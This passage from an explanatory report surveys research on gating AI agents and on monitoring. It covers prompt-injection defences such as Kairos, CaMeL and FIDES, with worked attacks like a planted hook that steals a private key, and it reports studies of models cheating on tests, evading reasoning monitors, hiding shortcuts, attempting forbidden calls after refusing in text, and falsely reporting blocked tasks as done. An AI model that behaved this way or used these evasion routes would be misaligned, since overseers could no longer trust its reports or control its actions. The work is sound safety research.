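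A limit on false alarms can also hold overall but fail for one group. One monitor in Gao's tests raised false alarms on 2.7% of all cases but on 14.3% of those that involved the messaging service Slack. The same could happen in the hospital with cancer patients, whose normal doses would be alarming for anyone else. The hospital would need enough labelled answers from the cancer ward to set and check a separate threshold for these patients.

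Attackers change the traffic on purpose. A false-alarm limit depends only on harmless answers, so it can still hold even if attackers find ways to get everything they want past the monitor. To detect a rise in false alarms or misses, the hospital has to keep labelling a random sample of new answers, including released ones. It will notice a rise in false alarms fairly quickly, but a rise in misses could go unnoticed for a long time, because at 100 violations per million answers, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one.

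## Experiments on gating the actions of AI agents

Many of an agent's actions take effect at once and can't be undone. The hospital can phone a patient who received a wrong answer, but it can't recall a record that its agent has emailed to a stranger. A harmful series of actions can also begin with a step that looks harmless. Suppose the agent saves a short script and runs it an hour later to copy patients' records to an outside server. Agents save scripts routinely, so if a monitor judged that step alone, nothing in it would justify a refusal.

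Most experiments on gating actions study *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads. The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 tasks and 629 test cases, each of which combines a task with a planted instruction. Researchers report how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes when not under attack.

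### How Kairos holds doubtful actions

*Kairos* (October 2026) runs the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and runs the monitor outside it. The agent can reach the real world only through its working folder, the network and the user's terminal. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote all reach the monitor as file operations or network requests, so the agent can't bypass restrictions on a file tool by using the shell, as the model in Gemini CLI did.

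A written policy makes the first decision:

1. If a rule forbids the action, Kairos refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the action (such as the recipient, the web address or the command) come from trusted sources, and the destination may receive the data, Kairos releases it.
3. Otherwise, Kairos holds the action.

What holding involves depends on whether the agent needs a real reply.

| Action | What Kairos does before the decision | Example |
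|---|---|---|
| File change | Applies it to a staged copy that only the agent can see | Editing a leaflet |
| Request whose reply only confirms success | Keeps the request back and gives the agent a stand-in reply | Sending an order to the pharmacy |
| Request whose reply the agent needs | Makes the agent wait for a decision | Fetching a web page |

A second decision-maker, the *oracle*, rules on the doubtful actions. It can be a person or a program, and in the tests it was a language model. The oracle reads the user's task, the policy, the agent's actions so far and the untrusted text that influenced them. It can release only actions the policy left undecided, so it can never overrule a refusal. If the oracle fails or returns something unreadable, Kairos refuses the action.

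The main example in *Kairos* shows why waiting can help:

1. Alice asks her agent to set up a code repository. The agent reads a guide in which Eve, the attacker, has planted an instruction to install a *pre-commit hook*, a script that runs automatically before each change is recorded in the repository.
2. The agent writes the hook. Many honest guides ask for one, so refusing every hook would break ordinary work. Kairos puts this one in the staged copy.
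3. The agent continues and records a change, which runs the hook inside the virtual machine.
4. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve. The policy refuses, so the key never leaves.
5. The oracle now has evidence of what the hook does and discards it. Alice's real folder never contained it.

A monitor that had to decide at the second step could still have blocked the theft later, but the hook would have stayed in Alice's folder. But waiting helps only if the evidence arrives in time. If Eve's hook did nothing for a week, the oracle would have to judge the hook from its text.

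### What the Kairos tests measured

The table compares defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Progent, one of the competing defences, limits the agent's tool calls using a policy that a language model derives from the task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
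| Classifier that looks for planted instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing every doubtful action | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

On ordinary tasks, the agent with Kairos completed only about two more of the 97 tasks than the undefended agent, and each configuration ran once. This suggests that the monitor did little or no harm to ordinary work, but it is weak evidence of an improvement. The improvement under attack is larger, plausibly because an agent that obeys a planted instruction often abandons its task, while Kairos's refusal notice includes an instruction to continue it.

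The strict version in the last row stopped about as many attacks but completed half as many ordinary tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the security, while holding actions and consulting the oracle let the agent complete more ordinary tasks. The experiment removed holding and the oracle together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. An oracle that ruled on every doubtful action immediately might have done nearly as well.

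The benchmarks also couldn't test the main argument for waiting. *Kairos* notes that none of them includes an attack made of individually legitimate steps, like Eve's. Because the benchmarks' tools are simulated, there was no virtual machine boundary to guard. An adapter instead passed each tool call to the monitor by name, so the results are evidence about the decision rules but don't show whether the real boundary catches every action.

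Two harder benchmarks gave mixed results. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to find out what to do as it goes. Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued after one held action succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued after two or more succeeded at 62% of it. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases with Kairos in place, compared with 52.4% with no defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the attacker's text as part of the user's request.

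Kairos has little overhead. It adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request. In ordinary runs, the policy released 83% of actions without calling the oracle, so oracle calls increased token use by only 17.7%. Under attack, the increase was 33.6%.

*Kairos* does not cover harm done by the agent's response text alone, so it would not stop the hospital's agent from telling a patient to take paracetamol every two hours. It also does not cover escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels or attacks that only stop the agent from working. The policy's checks rely on the agent not disguising data. Kairos recognises a value by comparing text, ignoring spaces and capitalisation, so an agent that encoded a patient's record before sending it could evade this check. The design would still ensure that every action went through the monitor and that nothing the monitor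 refused got out.

### Is Kairos read-only?

Kairos either sends a held request unchanged or doesn't send it, and it either copies staged file changes to the real folder or discards them, so it meets the definition of a read-only monitor. Like an edit automaton, it can hold actions back, but it never adds its own.

Kairos changes when actions happen, and sometimes their order. If the hospital's agent cancels an appointment and Kairos holds the cancellation for ten minutes, another patient may miss the free slot, even though the request itself is unchanged.

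The stand-in replies depart further from read-only monitoring, because they put text from the monitor into the agent's input. An agent that receives "order accepted" plans its next steps as if the pharmacy had the order. Kairos settles a held action before anything based on a stand-in reply can reach an outside party, but it doesn't hold the agent's messages to its own user. A nurse could therefore read that an order had gone through while Kairos was still holding it. If the oracle then refuses the order, Kairos can discard the staged files but can't erase the stand-in reply from the agent's memory, so it sends the agent a notice.

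The oracle also explains each refusal, and that notice includes the explanation. So although Kairos is read-only towards the outside world, it is not read-only towards the agent. A language model that has just read an attacker's text writes the agent a message, which can carry much more information than "release" or "withhold". A hospital that wanted a stricter separation could send a fixed notice and keep the explanation in the log, though the agent might then recover from refusals less well.

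### CaMeL and FIDES decide from the origin of data

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, track where each piece of data came from instead of searching its wording for malicious instructions.

Suppose a clerk asks the hospital's agent to summarise a doctor's letter and send the summary to the ward, but an attacker has added an instruction to the letter to send a copy to another address. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, a *privileged* model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program to read the letter, summarise it and send the result to the ward. A *quarantined* model with no tools reads the letter and writes the summary. The attacker's instruction can't add a step to the program, though it can still corrupt the summary.

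An attacker could still do harm through a step already in the program. For example, if the program takes the recipient's address from the letter, the attacker can choose the address. CaMeL therefore attaches two tags to every value, one for its sources and one for the people who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the agent choose each step as it goes. FIDES limits who may receive data and applies the integrity rule described earlier, so a planning model that had read the doctor's letter could no longer send messages. FIDES therefore stores the letter in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading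 its contents.

Sometimes an agent's next step depends on the hidden text, as when the hospital's agent needs to know whether a patient's email asks to move an appointment. A separate model can read the email and return only "yes" or "no", and the operator may decide that one bit of untrusted information is acceptable. Costa and colleagues describe this restriction but didn't use it in their main tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

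Both designs end with a gate that allows or denies a tool call, but they also control what the planning model reads. They require rebuilding the agent around a monitor, whereas Kairos can guard an unmodified agent.

### The price of tracking origins

Without policy checks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a basic AgentDojo agent and 21 on FIDES. With the checks on, neither agent allowed any attack that the researchers judged to be real. The checks therefore explain the perfect score, and hiding data in variables mainly lets the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed without attacks.

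| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than a basic agent under the same checks, but 34 points fewer than the same agent without checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the checked basic agent grew to 16 points.

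The perfect score depends partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, which real operators can't do because they don't know where the next attack will come from. FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original AgentDojo result, in which it stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security but not the performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026), using the small model GPT-4o-mini, also recorded no successful attacks and a completion rate of 30%. Both papers promote rival systems, as *Kairos*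 does, so their researchers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL.

Garby, Gordon and Sands also have a rival system, but their tests in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) help to explain the low scores. They ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 ordinary runs without the checks and 18 with them. Attacks succeeded in one of 240 completed security tests without the checks and in none of 231 with them. Writing the agent's program in advance was enough to stop attacks that needed a step the program would never contain. This covered 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, and the checks mattered for the other 47.

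The one successful attack occurred in a task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out instructions for any tool, which let the attacker choose the steps again. Garby and colleagues point out that several systems that track the origin of data fail on document-directed tasks like this one. If a user tells an agent to pay a bill as written, the origin of the data doesn't show whether the bill is genuine.

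CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues wrote a program that leaks whether an account balance exceeds a threshold. If the balance is high, the program skips a step that would have changed a variable, and CaMeL does not mark the variable because nothing changed it. That variable then determines whether the program sends an email. This is Denning's implicit flow again, though an attacker would first have to get such a program written. Dongol proved that refusals can leak information too. In one small agent modelled on CaMeL, an attacker who can see the contents of a refused request may learn about private notes, but one who sees only which tool the monitor refused learns nothing.

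Another problem appears when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies set. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A line planted in the applicant database was an instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the line as untrusted data. The third received it inside a message from the coordinating agent, treated the whole message as its user's instruction, and sent the email. Sending untrusted values through a separate channel prevented this. In a larger test, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channel.

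*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem for step-by-step agents, called stranding. An agent that has read untrusted text loses permissions, as under Biba's low-water mark, and the paper proves that no further reading can restore them. Its remedy is a temporary copy of the agent that reads the untrusted text and can return only a value from a fixed list. This keeps the main agent's context trusted, but an attacker could still make the copy pick the wrong value.

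Kravchenko and colleagues also show that a gate can check labels too early. Suppose a single tool reads a confidential file and emails it. If the gate checks only what the agent has read so far, it finds nothing confidential and allows the call. The gate also has to account for what the tool will read.

FIDES can use many tokens because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted versions had comparable task success, but the token overhead was 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES.

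### Temporal rules on recorded runs

Rules about order and time take less computation to check, since a small automaton or formula can apply them without another language model. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such rules on agent runs that other researchers had recorded. Five general rules required an approval before the agent deleted something, switched off a protection, moved money, sent data out or changed a device or setting. The researchers wrote them in a temporal logic that can name particular people and objects and set time limits, and checked the formal versions with an existing program, MonPoly.

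| Recorded runs | Number | Runs in which a rule raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack succeeded | 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| STAC, harmful chains of mostly innocent steps | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |

A gate that followed these rules would interrupt nearly three in ten ordinary runs, so Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules to choose runs for human review. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but raised alarms in 79.2% of ordinary runs. A list of risky tool names would have produced the same alarms as these temporal rules. AgentDojo gives the user one message at the start and no later chance to approve anything, so every payment or email broke a rule.

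The rules missed 577 successful AgentDojo attacks and 136 STAC chains. The missed STAC chains ended in actions outside the five categories, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar. The rules did much worse when the harm was mainly in the text. In R-Judge, a collection with many privacy leaks and much bad advice, they flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records and 44 of 270 safe ones.

A rule that used the history of a run discriminated better than one that stopped every payment. It stopped only payments to anyone who had not appeared as a payer or recipient in earlier account data. Alarms in 25 ordinary banking runs fell from 11 to 6, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But the monitor accepted any text laid out like account data, and when the researchers planted one such line naming the attacker, 94% of the alarms disappeared. Accepting names only from replies to lookups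 that the agent had actually made prevented this without reducing detection. An attacker who controlled the account system itself could still evade the rule.

None of the collections records the time of each action, so Kekatos and colleagues tested rules with real time limits, such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old", only on logs they had written. MonPoly gave the right verdicts, but this shows only that the logic can express such rules. How often the rules would catch a real attack or block legitimate work remains untested.

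### Combining monitors with different verdicts

A hospital might want one monitor to check the order of an AI agent's actions and another to check the text of its outgoing messages. These monitors need different inputs and may return different kinds of verdict. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a framework that gives each monitor only the information it needs and translates its verdicts into a common set, such as "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" and "error". A separate rule then determines what to do. In Ferrando's test, one rejection was enough to block an action.

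Ferrando tested two monitors on an agent that repairs computer systems and reports on its work. The first, a temporal monitor, allowed a repair only if there had been an approval within the last six steps and a backup point within the last three. It also rejected reports labelled secret. The second monitor checked each report's destination and searched its text for a password marker. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with a total of 34 decisions, six on unsafe actions and 28 on safe ones.

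| Active monitors | Unsafe actions let through | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | Everything |
| Temporal monitor | 2 of 6 | A forbidden destination and a secret report wrongly labelled as public |
| Report monitor | 2 of 6 | A missing approval and an out-of-date one |
| Both | 0 of 6 | Nothing in these sequences |

No combination blocked a safe action. However, Ferrando chose the sequences to show how the monitors complement each other, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence about real work. If any monitor's rejection blocks an action, wrongful refusals can add up. Two monitors that each wrongly refuse 5% of safe actions could together refuse up to 10%.

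The framework has to pass on enough information for a monitor to apply its rule. In another of Ferrando's tests, the rule required each incident report to have an approval for the same incident. When the framework removed the incident numbers, the monitor accepted an approval for incident A and let through a report about incident B. When the monitor received reports but not approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. Even filtering out irrelevant events can change a verdict if the rule counts steps, because an old approval then looks recent.

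A gate can also go wrong after it blocks an action. Suppose the hospital's rule is that the agent never requests a prescription without approval. One unapproved request breaks this rule permanently, even if the gate blocks it, so a gate that blocks everything once the rule is broken would then refuse even approved prescriptions. Ferrando's gate instead checks whether each new action would be safe after the actions that took effect, and the log still records the blocked attempt. This prevents every unsafe action only if every action goes through the gate, the checks correctly identify the unsafe ones, and the gate handles actions one at a time. If two actions arrive together, each may be safe after the earlier actions but unsafe after the other.

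## Experiments on whether monitoring changes the generator

A read-only monitor may affect the generator's later answers, even though it can't edit them. A hospital, for example, might mention the monitor in its chatbot's instructions. The chatbot might be told that the gate withheld a draft and write the next one differently. Or developers might use the monitor's verdicts to train the next version of the model, which could have a lasting effect on what the model writes.

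### The GAP study

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested agents with no monitor, with a silent monitor, and with a monitor that blocked forbidden actions. The February 2026 experiment used simulated tools and invented personal data. In one scenario, an agent at a drug company had a tool for querying clinical data, and the user asked it for everything on the patients in a trial.

| What varied | Settings | Number |
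|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 | 6 |
| Regulated domain | Pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law, computer infrastructure | 6 |
| Request | Seven forbidden (five using known tricks to get past safety training), two legitimate | 9 |
| Instructions | Neutral, stressing safety, encouraging tool use | 3 |
| Wording | Naming the tool, or giving only the goal | 2 |
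| Monitoring | Unmonitored, observed, enforced | 3 |
| Repeats | | 3 |

These settings combine to give 17,496 runs, of which 17,420 remained after Cartagena and Teixeira removed those with errors. In the "observed" mode, fixed rules checked and logged every tool call but never intervened, so the model received the same text as it would without a monitor. In the "enforced" mode, the rules blocked forbidden calls, sent the model a denial message, and removed personal data from tool results.

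The main measure was the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call. An attempt counted even if the gate blocked it. Under neutral instructions, silent observation changed this share by at most 2.7 percentage points for any model, and enforcement by at most 4.5. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The instructions made a much larger difference. For forbidden requests, the table shows the percentage of runs with no forbidden call, with all three monitoring modes combined.

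| Model | Neutral | Stressing safety | Encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Claude's lead comes mostly from not using tools. It made no tool call in 74% of its runs under neutral instructions. Among runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek oddly improved when encouraged to use tools, similarly because it made fewer calls under those instructions.

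The study is named for the gap between what a model writes and what it does. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 runs, but in 211 of these it had also attempted the forbidden call. Some of these calls may have been exploratory, made before the model decided to refuse. Even so, a monitor that read only the model's text would have missed them.

### What the GAP results can rule out

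Silent observation could not have affected the model, because the model's input was by design identical with and without the monitor. The 2.7-point difference must therefore be chance variation. The comparison is still useful because a larger difference might have revealed a fault, such as a logger that altered the tools' replies.

The result for enforcement is weaker evidence because, with about 252 runs per model in each mode, the study could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 percentage points. At a safe rate of 30%, each comparison has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so enforcement could have prevented one forbidden attempt in 20 undetected. Every mode used the same requests, so comparing the modes request by request might have detected a smaller effect.

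More data alone would not show whether refusals deter the model, because a single forbidden attempt made a run count as unsafe. The model learned about the gate only when the gate refused a forbidden call, so the run would count as unsafe even if the model never tried again. Enforcement could therefore hardly have improved the measure, except perhaps by removing personal data from permitted results. To test deterrence, researchers would have to count the model's attempts after the first refusal.

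Cartagena and Teixeira also counted runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then included personal data in its answer. Under neutral instructions, enforcement reduced these runs by 6 points (Claude) to 31 points (GLM). This isn't evidence for a read-only gate, because the gate also redacted tool results and the study doesn't separate the effect of redaction from that of blocking. A read-only gate might still achieve much the same reduction, since a blocked call returns no data.

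### Telling the model about the monitor

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested whether a notice about monitoring reduces cheating. In each programming task, the expected result of one check had been altered so that no correct program could pass. Any program that passed was therefore a cheat, and in practice it contained a special case for the faulty check. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the same 60 tasks with different sentences added to its instructions.

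| Added sentence | Tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 of 60 |

The notices had little or no effect on honest work. The model solved 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered tasks in every condition.

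The sentence with the largest effect doesn't mention a monitor. The notices may therefore work by restating a rule rather than by warning of detection. They would also work just as well if no monitor were running, since only their text reaches the model.

To check whether the notice moved the cheating elsewhere, Ghosh then gave the model an extra tool that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. The model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, against 6 with only the recording notice and 24 with no notice, and it wrote none of the four cheats with the extra tool. That rules out a return to the original level of cheating, but the test had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that large. The result covers only one model and one kind of cheating. Claude Haiku 5.5 cheated on only two tasks without a notice, too few to show an effect.

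Telling a model that it is monitored doesn't change every behaviour. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gave models questions that contained hints and measured how often their written reasoning mentioned the hints. The models mentioned them in 20.7% of ordinary trials and in 21.8% of 1,911 trials in which they had been told that their reasoning was monitored. If the trials were independent, the notice raised the rate by at most about four percentage points.

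Expecting a gate might make a model less careful. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and committed in its reasoning to not helping bypass security. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether to allow it. The gate blocked the attempts. One run doesn't show how common this is, but a hospital that tells its chatbot about a monitor should measure the chatbot's errors with that notice in place.

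### After a refusal

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of refusing an agent's action. One told the agent only that the action had not gone ahead. The other also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models of different sizes handled simulated customer-service requests for shops, airlines and phone companies. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed.

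| Model size (parameters) | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| 2 billion | 68.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| 4 billion | 83.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| 9 billion | 84.9 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| 27 billion | 77.7 | 75.9 | 71.2 |
| All models | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

With hints, the agents repeated fewer blocked calls and corrected 48 refused actions, compared with 34 after bare refusals. The largest model did worse with hints, but each task ran only once per condition, so differences of a few points for one model may be due to chance. The wording of a refusal affected what the agents proposed next, but neither version of the gate let through an action that its formal policy forbade.

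Agents that receive no guidance may get stuck. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeated a blocked call, or tried other forbidden ones, until they ran out of steps. *MENTOR*'s monitor therefore suggests an exact call that it would allow. This keeps the agent working, but the monitor is no longer read-only towards the generator, because it writes part of the agent's next action. A suggestion also carries more information out of the monitor than a bare refusal.

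Cartagena and Teixeira noticed that models behaved very differently after a refusal, though they did not measure the differences. Some models stopped, while others tried to reach the same data through different tools. In extreme cases, a model reported that it had completed a task that the gate had blocked. An agent that did this at the hospital might tell a nurse that it had sent a prescription request that the gate had blocked.

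### How verdicts shape a model in training

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, the monitor influences what the model learns to write.

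Suppose the original model writes answer *y* with probability P(*y*), the reward is *r*(*y*), and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, ideal training gives each answer a new probability proportional to

P(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

The overly strict monitor described earlier passed only the answer "ring the ward", which the chatbot wrote 20% of the time. If training gives one point for a passing answer and none for any other, that share changes as follows.

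| Penalty strength β | Share of first drafts that say "ring the ward" |
|---|---|
| No training | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

As β approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, the same result as unlimited retries. A limit on retries doesn't prevent this, because the preference is now part of the model. Someone reading the gate's log wouldn't notice it either, since nearly every first draft passes.

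Training on a monitor's verdicts can also make the monitor less useful for detecting errors. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 drafts contain dangerous advice, and the monitor detects 900 of them. If training removes exactly the kinds of draft that the monitor detects, the chatbot becomes much safer, but about 100 dangerous drafts remain and the monitor detects none of them. If those drafts score well on another part of the reward, such as patients' ratings, training may make them more common.

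### A near-zero score after training

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (October 2026), Zhou and Tao trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to solve short programming problems. The reward depended on one visible test, so the model could cheat by writing a program that just returned the answer to that test. Zhou and Tao used hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether a program worked more generally.

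Three monitors supplied penalties during training. One was a probe on the model's activations. The other two cut the model's written reasoning short, one at five points and the other at a single point, and checked whether the model would already give its final answer. When the model cheated, it usually settled on an answer early. In a test before training, all three monitors distinguished cheating from honest answers better than chance. Zhou and Tao trained the model three times with each monitor and compared the results with one unmonitored run.

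| Monitor used in training | Monitor's reading at the end | Outputs that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 98% |
| Probe | Almost zero in every run | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Five cuts | Median of zero in every run | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| One cut | Median of zero in every run | 93%, 13%, 9% |

For each monitor in the last two rows, the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. Someone who looked only at the median score could not have told apart the run with 9% cheating and the run with 93%.

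In the runs with heavy cheating, the model had learned to delay its answer. In one of them, all 128 sampled outputs began with a sentence about carefully reading the tests. This padding pushed the answer past the points that the monitor checked, and the model then wrote the same kind of fraudulent program as before.

The probe failed for a different reason. Zhou and Tao had tested it at the end of the program, but the training software applied it after an extra question and answer about whether the model had responded truthfully. Its score there was almost zero from the first recorded step. The model hadn't learned to evade the probe, because the probe had never given the model a useful signal. Testing the probe under training conditions would have revealed the mistake.

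The study doesn't show that such penalties are useless. Cheating stayed at or below 16% in three of the six runs with the two reasoning monitors, and in none of the other four runs. But if the monitors had made no difference, all three low-cheating runs would still have fallen in that group by chance one time in six. The penalty for moving away from the original model was also weak, and earlier experiments had often found evasion under weak penalties. Ten runs of one small model show that this failure can occur alongside a low score, but not how often training produces it. The hidden tests distinguished the runs, so a hospital that trains its chatbot against a monitor needs a separate check of the chatbot's answers.

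### Google's pressure on written reasoning

Google found a similar problem when it analysed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes earned the reward without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

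If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for open discussion of shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure suppressed the mentions, but a single pair of runs doesn't show how large the effect would be in another model.

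### Should verdicts enter training?

The main reason to use verdicts in training is that training can improve the generator's answers instead of only withholding bad ones, as a gate does. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest using the fixed rules from their study as a reward. In their view, models refuse in words and then act anyway partly because safety training has mostly judged text. Fixed rules could score millions of actions with little computation and without the errors of a model-based judge, provided the rules describe the right behaviour.

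*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that including a monitor of agents' written reasoning in the training reward made the agents more capable and better aligned when optimisation was light. With too much optimisation, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but hid their intentions. The paper therefore suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some of the benefit of training to keep the reasoning readable.

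OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning until someone finds a way to avoid this drawback. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Google's stricter commitment to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google still uses its monitors' findings to fix flaws in training environments, which removes opportunities to cheat without penalising the model for revealing them.

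In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity. According to TNW (2026), they asked developers to measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

The evidence doesn't support a ban on all training that uses monitor verdicts. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, Kaufmann and colleagues partly explain the disagreement by proposing that the damage depends on whether the rewards for reasoning and for results conflict. If a model gets more reward for cheating but loses reward for discussing it, it gets the most reward by cheating silently.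 Penalising the cheating itself doesn't create that conflict, but it requires a monitor that can detect the cheating without relying on the model to admit it.

Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not fully prevent training from obscuring it. Zhou and Tao also cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which training on outputs alone made models obscure their reasoning, even on other tasks. Mowshowitz thinks Google's limited use of its monitors' findings has probably done little to make reasoning harder to monitor. He thinks monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure.

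The hospital could use some verdicts to train the chatbot and reserve others to check it. Its dose rule is a good candidate for training, because the rule compares an answer with the record and padding can't change the result. The hospital could then check the trained chatbot with a different monitor and with nurses' judgements of a random sample, keeping both out of the reward. Even using either check to choose between finished models makes it less independent. If the hospital trains eight versions and launches the one with the fewest alarms from the reserved monitor, it may have picked the version whose errors that monitor is worst at detecting. The nurses would need to label a fresh sample of that version's answers to find out.

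## Cryptographic evidence that the monitor ran

Replays, crash tests and planted violations all require access to the gate, the monitor or the generator, which patients don't have. If the hospital's website promises that a monitor checks every answer, a patient still sees only the answer, which would look the same if someone had switched the monitor off. The hospital has the same problem if it rents the chatbot from a supplier that runs the monitor on its own computers.

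*Remote attestation* gives outsiders some evidence that the monitor ran. Special hardware signs a statement about which program ran and on what data, and outsiders can check the statement without looking inside the machine.

### How attestation works

The hardware provides an isolated area, called a *trusted execution environment* or *enclave*, that even the machine's operating system and administrator cannot read or change. Suppose the supplier runs the gate and the monitor in an enclave, and a patient asks about paracetamol.

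1. When the supplier starts the enclave, the hardware computes a hash of the program it loads. This hash is called the *measurement*, and any change to the program changes it.
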